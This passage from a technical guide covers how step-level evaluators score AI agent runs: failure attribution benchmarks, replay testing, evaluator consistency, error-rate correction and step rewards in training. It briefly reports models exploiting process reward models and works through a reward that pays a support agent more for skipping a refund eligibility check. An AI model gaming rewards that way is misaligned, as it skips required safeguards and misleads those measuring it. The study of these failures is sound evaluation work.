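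Fan and colleagues suggest that first errors are harder to find because one early mistake causes a series of later ones. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 4 of a ten-step run and every later step depends on that price. Under the error-propagation rule, steps 4 to 10 all count as wrong. An evaluator that marks steps as wrong only from step 6 onward still labels eight of the ten steps correctly, but it misplaces the first error.

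A step that inherits an error may also show stronger signs of failure than the step that introduced it, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls downstream contamination. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, and another left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison at step 16. The answer at step 19 was five films instead of six, but that step only repeated the result of step 16. To find the mistake, an evaluator has to compare step 16 with the ranking from step 12.

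Cascades may not explain the whole gap between 65.8% and 81.6%, because first-error accuracy is also a stricter measure. An evaluator that had an 81.6% chance of labelling each step correctly, independently of the others, would label all of the first five steps correctly only 36% of the time.

### Who&When and the decisive step

Researchers studying failure attribution usually look for the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the refund example, that is step 3. The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, labeled with the decisive step and the agent responsible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original accuracies in identifying the decisive step were 25.5% on one part of the dataset and 8.8% on the other. Later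 in 2025, *AgenTracer* reported that a small model trained for this task beat much larger general models by up to 18.18%.

The best of these results is from October 2026, when Deng and colleagues compared their method, DeFA, with seven others. The table shows four of the eight methods and each method's range across three 2026 models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max).

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
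|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole run | 14.7–17.9% | 46.2–46.7% | 60.9–72.8% |
| One call per step | 22.3–27.2% | 41.3–41.8% | 59.2–60.9% |
| Binary search (repeatedly choosing the half with the error) | 31.5–37.5% | 44.6–49.5% | 60.9–64.7% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 55.4–57.1% | 69.0–71.7% |

DeFA first maps how the steps depend on one another, for example which calculation used which retrieved value. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected later. In a final call, the model compares the candidates and judges, for each one, whether a correct alternative was available and would have saved the run. It judges this by reasoning about the transcript, without running the alternative.

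Even with newer models, a single call finds the exact step less than a fifth of the time, though it often comes close. With GLM-5.2, the single call was exactly right in 17.9% of runs and off by one step in another 28.8%, possibly because it blamed a neighbouring message or miscounted the steps. DeFA's advantage mostly disappears if a developer plans to read the three steps on either side anyway, although that range can cover seven steps of a ten-step run.

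Injected errors are much easier to locate. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting a failure. On 300 of its text runs, a single call found the right step 68.3% to 71.7% of the time, and DeFA found it 76.3% to 80.3% of the time. The steps before the injected failure come from a successful run, so they probably contain few other mistakes that could mislead an evaluator. Accuracy will probably be lower on the shop's own failures.

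### TRAIL and the full list of errors

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to list every error in a run, giving its location and assigning it to one of 21 categories. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs on web research and coding tasks, almost six per run. About 42% of these were formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, and annotators rated about 44% of those as low-impact. An evaluator could therefore find most of the errors in a run without finding the one that made the run fail.

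In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall results. It located 54.6% of errors in web research and 23.8% in coding. It scored 18.3% and 5.0% on identifying location and category together. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding runs because the records were too long.

Evaluators have improved since then. In May 2025, the best F1 for identifying error categories was 0.39 for web research and 0.21 for coding. In October 2026, Sauron reached 0.53 and 0.68 on TRAIL's runs, as mentioned earlier. Sanayei and colleagues report that it also beat TRAIL's own evaluator at locating errors and at identifying both their location and category.

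Scores for identifying both an error's location and its category aren't always comparable. Sanayei and colleagues measure recall, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) measures precision, so an evaluator that lists many false errors could have high recall but low precision.

### Always naming the last step

An evaluator can get a high score for locating failures without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step, and it was right 67% to 96% of the time on their τ-bench runs.

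The rule works because of how the failures are labeled. In most of them, the agent gave up while the customer's goal was still achievable. No single step ruined the run, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end.

Naagarajan and Streif used the database to count the failures that have a decisive step. After each change the agent made, a program checked whether the correct actions could still produce the target state. The decisive step is the first change after which they can't. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. The share was about 2% in retail tasks and nearly 40% in airline tasks. On those 66 failures, always naming the last step did little better than chance. The agent succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so a stronger agent might fail in different ways.

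They recommend reporting how much an evaluator improves on the best rule that uses only a step's position, such as always naming the first, middle or last step. The methods they tested did no better than the best such rule on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

If an agent should have issued a refund but never did, "the agent never called the refund tool" is a more useful diagnosis than a step number.

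### Testing a cause by replay

If the shop says that step 3 caused the bad refund, it is making a claim about a run that never happened, in which the agent checked the right order. It can test the claim by producing that run:

1. Restore the environment, the conversation and the simulated customer to the point just before step 3.
2. Substitute the corrected action and let the same agent continue to the end. Do this K times.
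3. Restore the same point, keep the original action and let the agent continue another K times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

With p₁ as the success rate after the correction and p₀ as the rate with the original action, the estimated effect and its standard error are:

D = p₁ − p₀

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₀(1 − p₀)/K]

Suppose the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 replays with the correction and in 3 of 20 without it. Then D is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.13. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.80, so the correction clearly helps, but we don't know precisely by how much. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way could take about 190 replays of each kind.

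The replays with the original action are necessary because agents sometimes recover by chance. If this agent recovers from its mistake 30% of the time, even a useless correction would be followed by success in 30% of replays. A harmless change at another step is also worth testing, in case any intervention makes the agent more careful.

Often nobody knows the right correction. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead has the agent choose its action at a given step again, continues the run many times, and checks how often the failure still occurs. But repeating an early choice also gives the agent another chance at every later step, so harmless early steps can seem important. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step where choosing again still has a clear effect on how often it occurs.

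Even two methods that replay the run can identify different steps. In the refund example, redrawing step 4 would probably change nothing, because the agent has just read "eligible" and would issue the refund again, so Shah's rule would point to step 3. Naagarajan and Streif's database check would point to step 4 if the shop can't reverse refunds.

### What replay needs and where it fails

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, then ran five restored copies from each state. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshots left out the position of the random number generator.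 Once the snapshots included it, every copy matched the original.

The shop should therefore compare restored runs with the original, since comparing restored copies only with each other can miss this kind of error. An exact match isn't always necessary. None of the mismatches changed the final grade in this test, though the agent was a fixed program instead of a language model. Measuring a difference in success rates only requires that restored runs succeed as often as the original would have.

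Testing all ten steps of a run with 20 replays of each kind takes 400 continuations. If none of the steps mattered and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten 95% intervals would still exclude zero about 40% of the time.

**Failures that require two errors.** Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step saves the run, so each seems fully responsible. Shah's test case has two such steps, and the published total implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing one step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.40, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, an effect of only 0.91.

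Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, solve this by averaging a step's effect over the possible combinations of redrawn steps. Redrawing one step has an effect of 0.70 if the other stays as it was and 0.21 if the other is redrawn too. The average is 0.455, and Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps. The program has passed only synthetic tests like this one. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the length of the run.

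The opposite problem occurs when a run contains two errors and either one alone would make it fail. The run still fails if only one is corrected, so single-step replay would identify neither as a cause.

Shah's method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so the shop again needs a test copy of its live services. The copy may lack whatever caused the failure, such as a slow payment provider.

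Replay can help locate a fault only if the fault affects the measured outcome. The original unchecked refund left the database in the correct state, so adding the eligibility check would not change the success rate. Replay would be informative here only if the shop also counted a refund without a check as a failure.

### Using a root cause that nobody has replayed

Replay is still rare in research. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model counted only one paper that restored a state in the middle of a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other counted three. Most root causes that the shop reads about, or gets from its own evaluator, will be untested.

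The step an evaluator names as the root cause is a good place to start reading, even if it hasn't been tested. DeFA with GLM-5.2 named the wrong step in 47% of the Who&When runs, but it was within three steps of the right one in 72%. The evaluator can also reduce the amount of replay needed. Testing three candidate steps takes 120 continuations instead of 400, though the real cause may not be among them.

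The shop can also test a fix directly. If the evaluator repeatedly flags the agent for checking the wrong order, the shop could make the refund tool reject any order the agent hasn't checked and see whether bad refunds become rarer. Deng and colleagues ran a similar test by giving DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual feedback, so the diagnoses were evidently useful even if some were wrong about the step.

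Counting untested causes is riskier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks in a set of attacks on agents arrived through responses from online services. Since 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, the figure mostly reflects how the benchmark was built, not how dangerous those responses are. Likewise, if the shop's evaluator attributes 60% of failures to the eligibility check, the shop should find out how many successful runs contain the same mistake, and replay a sample of the failures, before it reports 60% as the share the check caused.

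## Repeating, correcting and reporting the scores

If the evaluator flags 7% of the support agent's steps one month and 9% the next, the agent may have got worse. The evaluator may also have judged the same behaviour differently or caught a larger share of the errors, or a few bad runs may account for the whole increase.

### Scoring the same runs twice

The simplest check is to have the evaluator score the same runs again. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.5 on tasks with a checklist of requirements, some for the result and some for how the agent worked. The evaluator's two passes over 50 tasks differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions, a kappa of 0.91. Each pass differed from human judgments about as often, on 3.6% and 3.4% of decisions.

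Yet one headline score, the share of tasks on which the agent met every process requirement, fell from 26% in the first pass to 20% in the second, a difference of three tasks. All-or-nothing scores like this are sensitive because one changed decision can change the result for a whole task. In a sample that experts audited, tasks had about eight process requirements each. If every decision had a 3.3% chance of changing, independently of the others, nearly a quarter of such tasks would contain at least one change. The shop would have the same problem if it reported the share of runs without a wrong step.

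Averages are steadier than individual scores because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In a test on chat answers, not agent runs, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. *MiroEval* (2026) scored four research agents three times each. The standard deviation of the overall score was between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and the ranking stayed the same, although scores on single dimensions moved more. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, repeated its evaluator calls ten times. The noise was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. A rerun is therefore unlikely to make a bad agent look good, but it could easily reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

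Scores are also more repeatable on some criteria than on others. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reran its evaluators on web research runs from *TRAIL*. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.93 for how efficiently the agent worked and 0.91 for its choice of tools, but lower for the quality of its plan and the consistency of its logic. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) ran its scoring twice on three agent tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.76 for executability and 0.61 for safety. The safety correlation may understate how repeatable the scoring is, because several safety scores were at or near the maximum, leaving little difference to rank.

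### When only the software changes

Mohammadi ran the same model, with the same weights and seed, on two versions of Ollama, the program that serves the model. The temperature was set to 0, which is meant to remove randomness, but the step-checking evaluator's answers on 400 runs still changed between versions. More detailed answers changed more often.

| Part of the answer | Unchanged on the newer version |
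|---|---|
| Faulty or correct | 98% |
| Step where the fault occurred | 94% |
| Type of fault | 83% |
| Stated confidence | 67% |
| Explanation, word for word | 0% |

The reply-only evaluator was much less stable and gave the same verdict on 289 of the 400 runs. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, its recall fell from between 34% and 76% to between 20% and 26%. Mohammadi had also changed the output format, but a rerun with the old format produced the same decisions, so the format wasn't the cause.

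Paired discrimination on these faults was zero both before and after the update, so the update only made the evaluator flag less often. If a team had been tracking the flag rate, its agent would have appeared to improve.

It makes sense to keep a fixed set of old runs and rescore it after every change to the evaluator's model, prompt or software. If the labels change, the shop can rescore last month's runs with the new version before comparing them with this month's. The provider of a hosted model may change its software unannounced, so the shop should also repeat the check when nothing seems to have changed.

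### Why voting may not help

If answers vary between reruns, an obvious remedy is to ask three times and take the majority. Suppose an evaluator is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The majority of three answers is then right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of cases. But if the evaluator makes the same mistakes every time, the majority is still right in only 80%.

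Mohammadi's step-checking evaluator was close to the second case. Using three votes instead of one raised the time per run from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds, with no measurable gain. Recall went from 85.7% to 84.3%, and false alarms went from 0 to 1 in 100 correct runs. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42, none of the three votes flagged the run, so no voting rule could have caught them.

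Flagging a run if any of the three answers flagged it would have raised recall on invented promises from 16% to 36%, but also raised the number of false alarms from 1 to 2. If 5% of runs were faulty, precision would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.70. Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the answers, so it might do worse on new runs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) seems more favourable to voting. In its tests on single responses, a majority of 11 answers was enough, on average, to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. The majority of 50 is only the evaluator's usual answer, though, so voting can reduce noise in the labels but doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

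Votes from different models may help more if the models make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between evaluators' errors as a property to measure separately from their accuracy. The shop can measure both on a few dozen labelled steps before it pays for a second model.

### Changing to another evaluator model

*SkillForgeBench* also scored the same runs with Sonnet 5.5, a model from a different company. The table shows the share of the 50 tasks on which one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, met every requirement. (A skill here is a set of written instructions for a kind of task.)

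| Requirements | GPT-5.5, two passes | Sonnet 5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result, agent without the skill | 28%, 30% | 12% | 28% |
| Result, agent with the skill | 52%, 56% | 30% | 54% |
| Process, agent with the skill | 26%, 20% | 8% | 20% |

Sonnet 5.5 was much stricter than GPT-5.5 and the human judges. If the shop replaced GPT-5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 as its judge between one month's scores and the next, its agent would appear to have got far worse.

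The ranking of the three agents in this test didn't change, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that their checklists are robust. I would be cautious about the order of the top two, though. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 on process by a single task under each evaluator, 26% to 24% under one and 8% to 6% under the other, and GPT-5.5's score had changed by three tasks on its own rerun.

Evaluators differ less when they have a reference answer. In *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged the final results of six agents on 101 tasks. For every agent, the three success rates were within two percentage points. The evaluators mostly had to decide whether two answers matched despite differences in format. The shop has no reference answer for whether a particular lookup was sensible, so it should expect evaluators to differ more on step scores.

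### Favouring the same model family

An evaluator might also be lenient towards agents built on a related model. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant sign of this, but they compared only how often evaluators flagged each agent. The table compares how many of those flags in the customer-support runs fell on steps that human reviewers considered faultless.

| Evaluator | Wrong flags on GPT-OSS-20B's steps | Wrong flags on Qwen3-235B's steps |
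|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 23 of 218 (11%) | 38 of 157 (24%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 89 of 219 (41%) | 91 of 206 (44%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 of 117 (10%) | 10 of 87 (11%) |

At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B's flags were wrong more than twice as often for the Qwen3 agent as for the agent from its own model family. This could be bias towards its own family, but the Qwen3 agent also seems to have made fewer mistakes, and when there are fewer real errors to find, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Qwen3 agent also received more wrong flags, 38 compared with 23, over a similar number of runs. But a difference of 15 flags could be chance, and the other two evaluators don't show it.

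The other tests don't show favouritism either. Sonnet 5.5 lowered the strict process scores of Opus 4.8, which is from its own family, and GLM-5.2 by 18 points each. In Yin and colleagues' test, the Claude evaluator credited the Claude agent with one fewer success than the other two evaluators did. These comparisons involve few models, and most concern whole tasks, so own-family bias in step scores remains largely untested. An agent's written reasoning can also sway an evaluator, regardless of either model's family.

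The evaluator's error rates may differ between agents, which matters more to the shop than the cause does. Such differences can make a comparison of agents misleading even after the shop has corrected the scores.

### From flag rate to error rate

The share of steps an evaluator flags isn't the share that are wrong, because it misses some errors and flags some faultless steps. If π is the true error rate, then

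flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the rounded example based on SeekJudge-9B, the evaluator flagged 372 of 5,000 steps (7.4%), and 500 steps (10%) were wrong. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% and its recall was 33.1%. The formula gives 2.8 / 28.5, or about 10%, which has to match the true rate because the recall and false-alarm rate came from the same steps. The formula is useful when the shop applies those two rates to new steps that nobody has labelled.

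The correction goes wrong when the evaluator's rates on one agent don't hold for another. Suppose a second agent also gets 10% of its steps wrong, but its mistakes are easier to spot, so the evaluator's recall on them is 50%.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 33.1% | 50% |
| Flag rate | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| Corrected with the first agent's recall | 10% | 16% |
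| Corrected with each agent's own recall | 10% | 10% |

On the raw flag rate, the second agent wrongly looks worse than the first by less than two points. If the shop uses the first agent's recall to correct both rates, the gap grows to six points. The shop therefore needs to measure recall and false alarms separately for each agent it compares, and again after a major change to an agent.

Recall on planted faults is a poor substitute for recall on natural ones. Mohammadi's evaluator caught 88% of planted early stops but only 46% of natural ones. When false alarms are rare, the corrected rate is roughly the flag rate divided by the recall, so using 88% instead of 46% would cut the estimate almost in half.

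Small samples also make the correction imprecise. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen steps, each from a different run, and mark 40 as wrong. The evaluator flagged 13 of these 40 and 17 of the other 360. Its recall is then 33%, but with only 40 errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 49%. Even if the shop knew the flag rate and the false-alarm rate exactly, the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. If recall is close to the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by almost zero and the result is meaningless. The formula can also return a negative number when an agent's flag rate is lower than the evaluator's usual false-alarm rate.

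Even a good correction only fixes the total. It estimates how many steps the evaluator missed, but can't say which ones.

### Combining human and evaluator labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use a small human sample. It starts from the evaluator's flag rate on all the steps and adds the average difference between human and evaluator labels on the steps that have both:

estimate = flag rate on all steps + (human error rate − flag rate on the labelled steps)

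In the sample of 400 steps, people marked 40 (10%) as wrong and the evaluator flagged 30 (7.5%), a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Adding that difference to the evaluator's 7.4% flag rate on the 5,000 other steps gives an estimated error rate of 9.9%. For the second agent, people would label 400 of its own steps. If they again found 40 errors, and the evaluator flagged 20 of those and 17 correct steps, the difference would be about 0.8 points. Adding it to the evaluator's 9.1% flag rate on that agent's other steps would also give 9.9%.

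The method doesn't assume that the evaluator is equally good on both agents. It requires a random human sample from the same kind of runs that the evaluator scored, including steps it didn't flag. The correction formula can take less work over time, because the shop can reuse the measured rates next month if neither the agent nor the evaluator has changed.

The better the evaluator's labels are, the more they add. The table gives the standard error of the estimated error rate in percentage points, assuming for now that steps are independent.

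| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 1.5 |
| The same, plus 5,000 labels from the weak evaluator | 1.7 |
| The same, plus 5,000 labels from an evaluator with 90% recall and 1% false alarms | 0.8 |

With the weak evaluator, the shop would do better to ignore the 5,000 automatic labels and report the estimate from the human sample alone. The evaluator and people disagree on so many steps that the correction adds more noise than the extra labels remove. A refined version of the correction gives the evaluator's labels less weight when they are less informative, which would bring the standard error down to about 1.4. Using human labels alone, the shop would need about 1,400 of them to match the precision it gets with the strong evaluator.

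This is a useful test of whether step scores are worth using to estimate an error rate. A weak evaluator may still help find errors to examine.

### Steps in the same run

All these calculations are too optimistic if the 5,000 steps come from far fewer runs. An agent that misreads a price may also get the next six steps wrong, and the shop learns little more from those seven errors than from one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes the general point that each step conditions the next, so treating steps as independent is hard to defend. A label scheme with error propagation makes this dependence stronger.

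The design effect measures how much information the shop loses. With m steps per run and a correlation ρ between the labels of two steps in the same run, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each run has 20 steps and the correlation is 0.3 (an invented figure), the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 5,000 steps from 250 runs then carry about as much information as 5,000 / 6.7 ≈ 746 independent steps. Standard errors are √6.7, or about 2.6, times as large as they would be if all the steps were independent.

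Correlation between steps can change the conclusion. The second agent's flag rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than the first's. Treating the steps as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.8 points, which looks like a clear difference. Allowing for the correlation widens the interval to between −1.1 and 4.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Doubling the length of each run to 40 steps would raise the equivalent number of independent steps only from 746 to 787, while doubling the number of runs would raise it to 1,493. The correlation also reduces the advantage of the strong evaluator in the previous table. Its 5,000 labels come from only 250 runs, so the standard error rises from 0.8 to 1.3 points, close to the 1.5 points for human labels alone.

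The human sample has the same problem if people label complete runs. Twenty runs of 20 steps give 400 labels, but these carry only about as much information as 60 independent ones. Labelling one step from each of 400 runs gives much more information per label, but it takes more work because the labeller has to read the earlier part of every run to judge the step.

The shop doesn't have to estimate the correlation to get a reasonable interval. It can use a bootstrap that resamples whole runs:

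1. Draw 250 runs at random from the 250, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score from all the steps in the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the agent attempts each task several times, those attempts are related too, so the shop should resample whole tasks and keep all the attempts at each task together. *SkillForgeBench* resamples tasks for this reason. If two agents attempt the same tasks, the shop should calculate the difference between their scores in every draw. This usually gives a narrower interval because a hard task affects both scores.

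Related cases can be harder to notice than this. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four different sentences, so an interval that treats the promises as independent understates how much the result could change with four other sentences.

### What to report

A step score is hard to interpret without the following details. The entries are invented, but they use the numbers for the first agent.

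| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Label scheme | A step is wrong if it breaks policy, contradicts a tool output or harms the result, judged on what the agent knew at the time. No error propagation. |
| Evidence shown | Request, full policy, all earlier calls, tool response and state diff. No agent reasoning. |
| Evaluator version | Model, prompt, serving software and settings, all with version numbers. A rerun changed 3% of labels. |
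| Human sample | 400 random steps from 400 runs, including unflagged steps. People marked 10% as wrong (95% interval 7–13%). |
| Recall for this agent | 13 of 40 errors, or 33% (19–49%) |
| False-alarm rate for this agent | 17 of 360 faultless steps, or 5% (3–7%) |
| Flag rate, with an interval by run | 7.4% of 5,000 steps in 250 runs (5.6–9.3%) |

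## Using step scores to choose runs and train agents

An error rate describes an agent's behaviour over many runs. To pick the best of several runs, or to train the agent, the shop needs one number for each run, and its choice of formula affects which runs rank highest.

### From step labels to one number

Suppose the support agent handles the same refund request in four ways, and the evaluator labels each step +1 or −1 without error propagation.

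| Run | Share of +1 | Number of +1 | Sum | Lowest label | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the eligibility check, then refunds (6 steps) | 100% | 6 | 6 | +1 | 4 of 4 |
| Skips the check (5 steps) | 80% | 4 | 3 | −1 | 4 of 4 |
| Skips the check but makes four extra lookups that seem useful (9 steps) | 89% | 8 | 7 | −1 | 4 of 4 |
| Verifies the customer, finds the order and stops (2 steps) | 100% | 2 | 2 | +1 | 2 of 4 |

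None of the five measures puts the correct run alone at the top. Counting or adding up labels favours long runs, so the extra lookups more than offset the unchecked refund. The share and the lowest label are the same for the correct run and the one that stopped early, and subgoals don't reflect the broken rule. Combining two measures works better here, because only the correct run completes all four subgoals without a −1.

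Early stopping also inflated the share of correct steps for the weakest agent in Fan and colleagues' study. Even so, this share separates good runs from bad ones better than the number of correct steps does. On GAIA's web research tasks, people marked 81% of steps as correct in successful runs and 27% in failed ones. But failed runs were almost twice as long, so the average number of correct steps differed much less, at about 3.2 in successful runs and 2.1 in failed ones.

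Adding up scores can also cause problems in training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that summing the scores of future steps was a primary cause of models exploiting process reward models. Using the lowest future score instead substantially reduced this exploitation, though that result comes from written reasoning, not from agents acting in an environment.

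A run's lowest label is very sensitive to false alarms. SeekJudge-9B has a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. If its false alarms were independent, a faultless run of 20 steps would have a 61% chance of getting at least one −1.

### Picking one run out of eight

Fan and colleagues tested several of these measures by using them to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. "Outcome only" picks the first run the evaluator predicts will succeed. "Outcome, then steps" uses step scores to choose among the runs with that prediction. The table shows how often the chosen run was right and how often each evaluator's step labels matched people's on GAIA.

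| Evaluator | Step accuracy | Outcome only | Number of +1 | Share of +1 | Outcome, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 48.3% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 53.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.8% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.2% | 56.6% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 73.8% | 56.6% | 49.1% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

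(The paper calls these models generators in one place and step evaluators in another. The second description fits better, because it gives a single majority-vote score and a single upper limit for all five.)

Taking the most common answer among the eight runs, without an evaluator, was right 49.1% of the time. Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini beat that by more than a couple of percentage points. A perfect evaluator would have reached 77.4%, because all eight runs were wrong on the remaining tasks.

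Adding step scores to the outcome prediction helped with every evaluator, most of all with the Qwen3 thinking model. However, the comparison favors step scores, because the outcome-only method simply picks the first run predicted to succeed. A more finely graded score for the whole run might also have helped. The differences are small too. All the percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, and if that is the size, the rise from 56.6% to 64.2% is four tasks.

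Step accuracy was a poor guide to how well an evaluator chose among runs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking matched people's labels much less often than Gemini did, but its combined score was higher. An evaluator can mislabel many steps and still choose well if it makes similar mistakes on all eight runs.

The error-propagation rule also affected the results. When the evaluators judged each step independently instead, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that propagation helps if the evaluator can reliably recognise a chain of errors. Under the rule, a run loses most of its score if the agent makes an early mistake and never corrects it. This is useful if the mistake is real, but a false alarm at the same point lowers the score just as much.

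For refunds, the shop would have to make the eight attempts in a test copy, or choose among proposed actions before the agent carries one out.

*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use step scores to choose actions without changing the model. After each run, an LLM evaluator scores every step, and the system stores the situation, the action and the total of the scores from that point on, with later scores counting for less. When the agent next faces a similar situation, the system raises the probability of actions that did better than average in similar situations and lowers the probability of the others. In one web task, the agent had to find customer reviews and initially gave the "Catalog" link a higher score (0.90) than "Marketing" (0.70). Using past runs, the system changed the scores to 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing", which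 was where the reviews were.

The success rate averaged 47.0% over five attempts at each WebArena task, compared with 35.6% for the same model without memory and 41.4% for one that just read records of its earlier runs. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step scores, because the methods also use their memories differently. The paper warns that the agent may get worse if the evaluator credits the wrong steps.

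### Adding step scores to a training reward

Training changes the model, so the agent's later behaviour depends on what the evaluator rewarded. The training systems below build on a method called GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets a reward, R. The advantage of an attempt is

advantage = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group.

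The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat the others.

Wan and colleagues calculate R from SeekJudge's two outputs, a score for the whole run and a score for each step:

R = run score + 2 × average step score

Their step scores range from −0.15 to +0.15, so the second part can add or subtract at most 0.30. Using the average keeps an agent from earning more just by taking more steps. But every step in a run gets the same advantage, so if the agent makes one bad refund in an otherwise excellent run, training can make that refund more likely too.

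Averaging can also give the agent a higher reward for skipping the eligibility check before a refund. For an eligible customer, the refund would probably count as a milestone, worth +0.15. If the other steps are neutral, the average is 0.15/5 = 0.030 without the check and 0.15/6 = 0.025 with it. After doubling, the agent earns 0.06 if it skips the check and 0.05 if it runs it.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even this small difference can have a large effect. Suppose four of eight attempts skip the check, four run it, and all eight get the same run score. The attempts that skip the check then get an advantage of +1 and those that run it get −1, as if the four careful runs had failed outright. The shop would have to make the check a subgoal or penalise its absence before training on this reward.

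### Did the step scores help?

Wan and colleagues trained two small desktop agents on OSWorld tasks, with a separate model for each of three domains (the Chrome browser, presentations and the operating system). They compared SeekJudge with OSWorld's rules and two existing evaluators. The table shows success on held-out test tasks, measured by OSWorld's rules and averaged over five points during training.

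| Reward used in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.91% | 30.15% |
| CUAJudge | 24.50% | 25.11% |
| OS-Themis | 22.53% | 25.63% |
| SeekJudge | 27.99% | 31.63% |

SeekJudge beat the rules by 3.3 points on average, with a reported standard error of 1.15. Because the noise was estimated from only three pairs of repeated runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.4 to 6.9 points, and includes zero. Most of the lead comes from UI-TARS. For Qwen3-VL-8B alone, the lead is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so it could easily be chance.

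It is surprising that training on an evaluator's scores could beat training on the rules when the rules also measure the results. The agents trained on the rules did best on the training tasks (56.2% against 48.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B), so they may have learned more that was specific to those tasks.

The step scores may not explain much of SeekJudge's lead. In a separate comparison with UI-TARS on presentations, test success was 30.4% with the rules, 35.9% with SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict, 33.6% with its graded run score, and 38.8% with the graded score plus step scores. The pass-or-fail verdict, which uses no step scores, gained 5.5 points over the rules, compared with 8.4 for the graded score plus step scores. Adding step scores to the graded score gained 5.2 points, but the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

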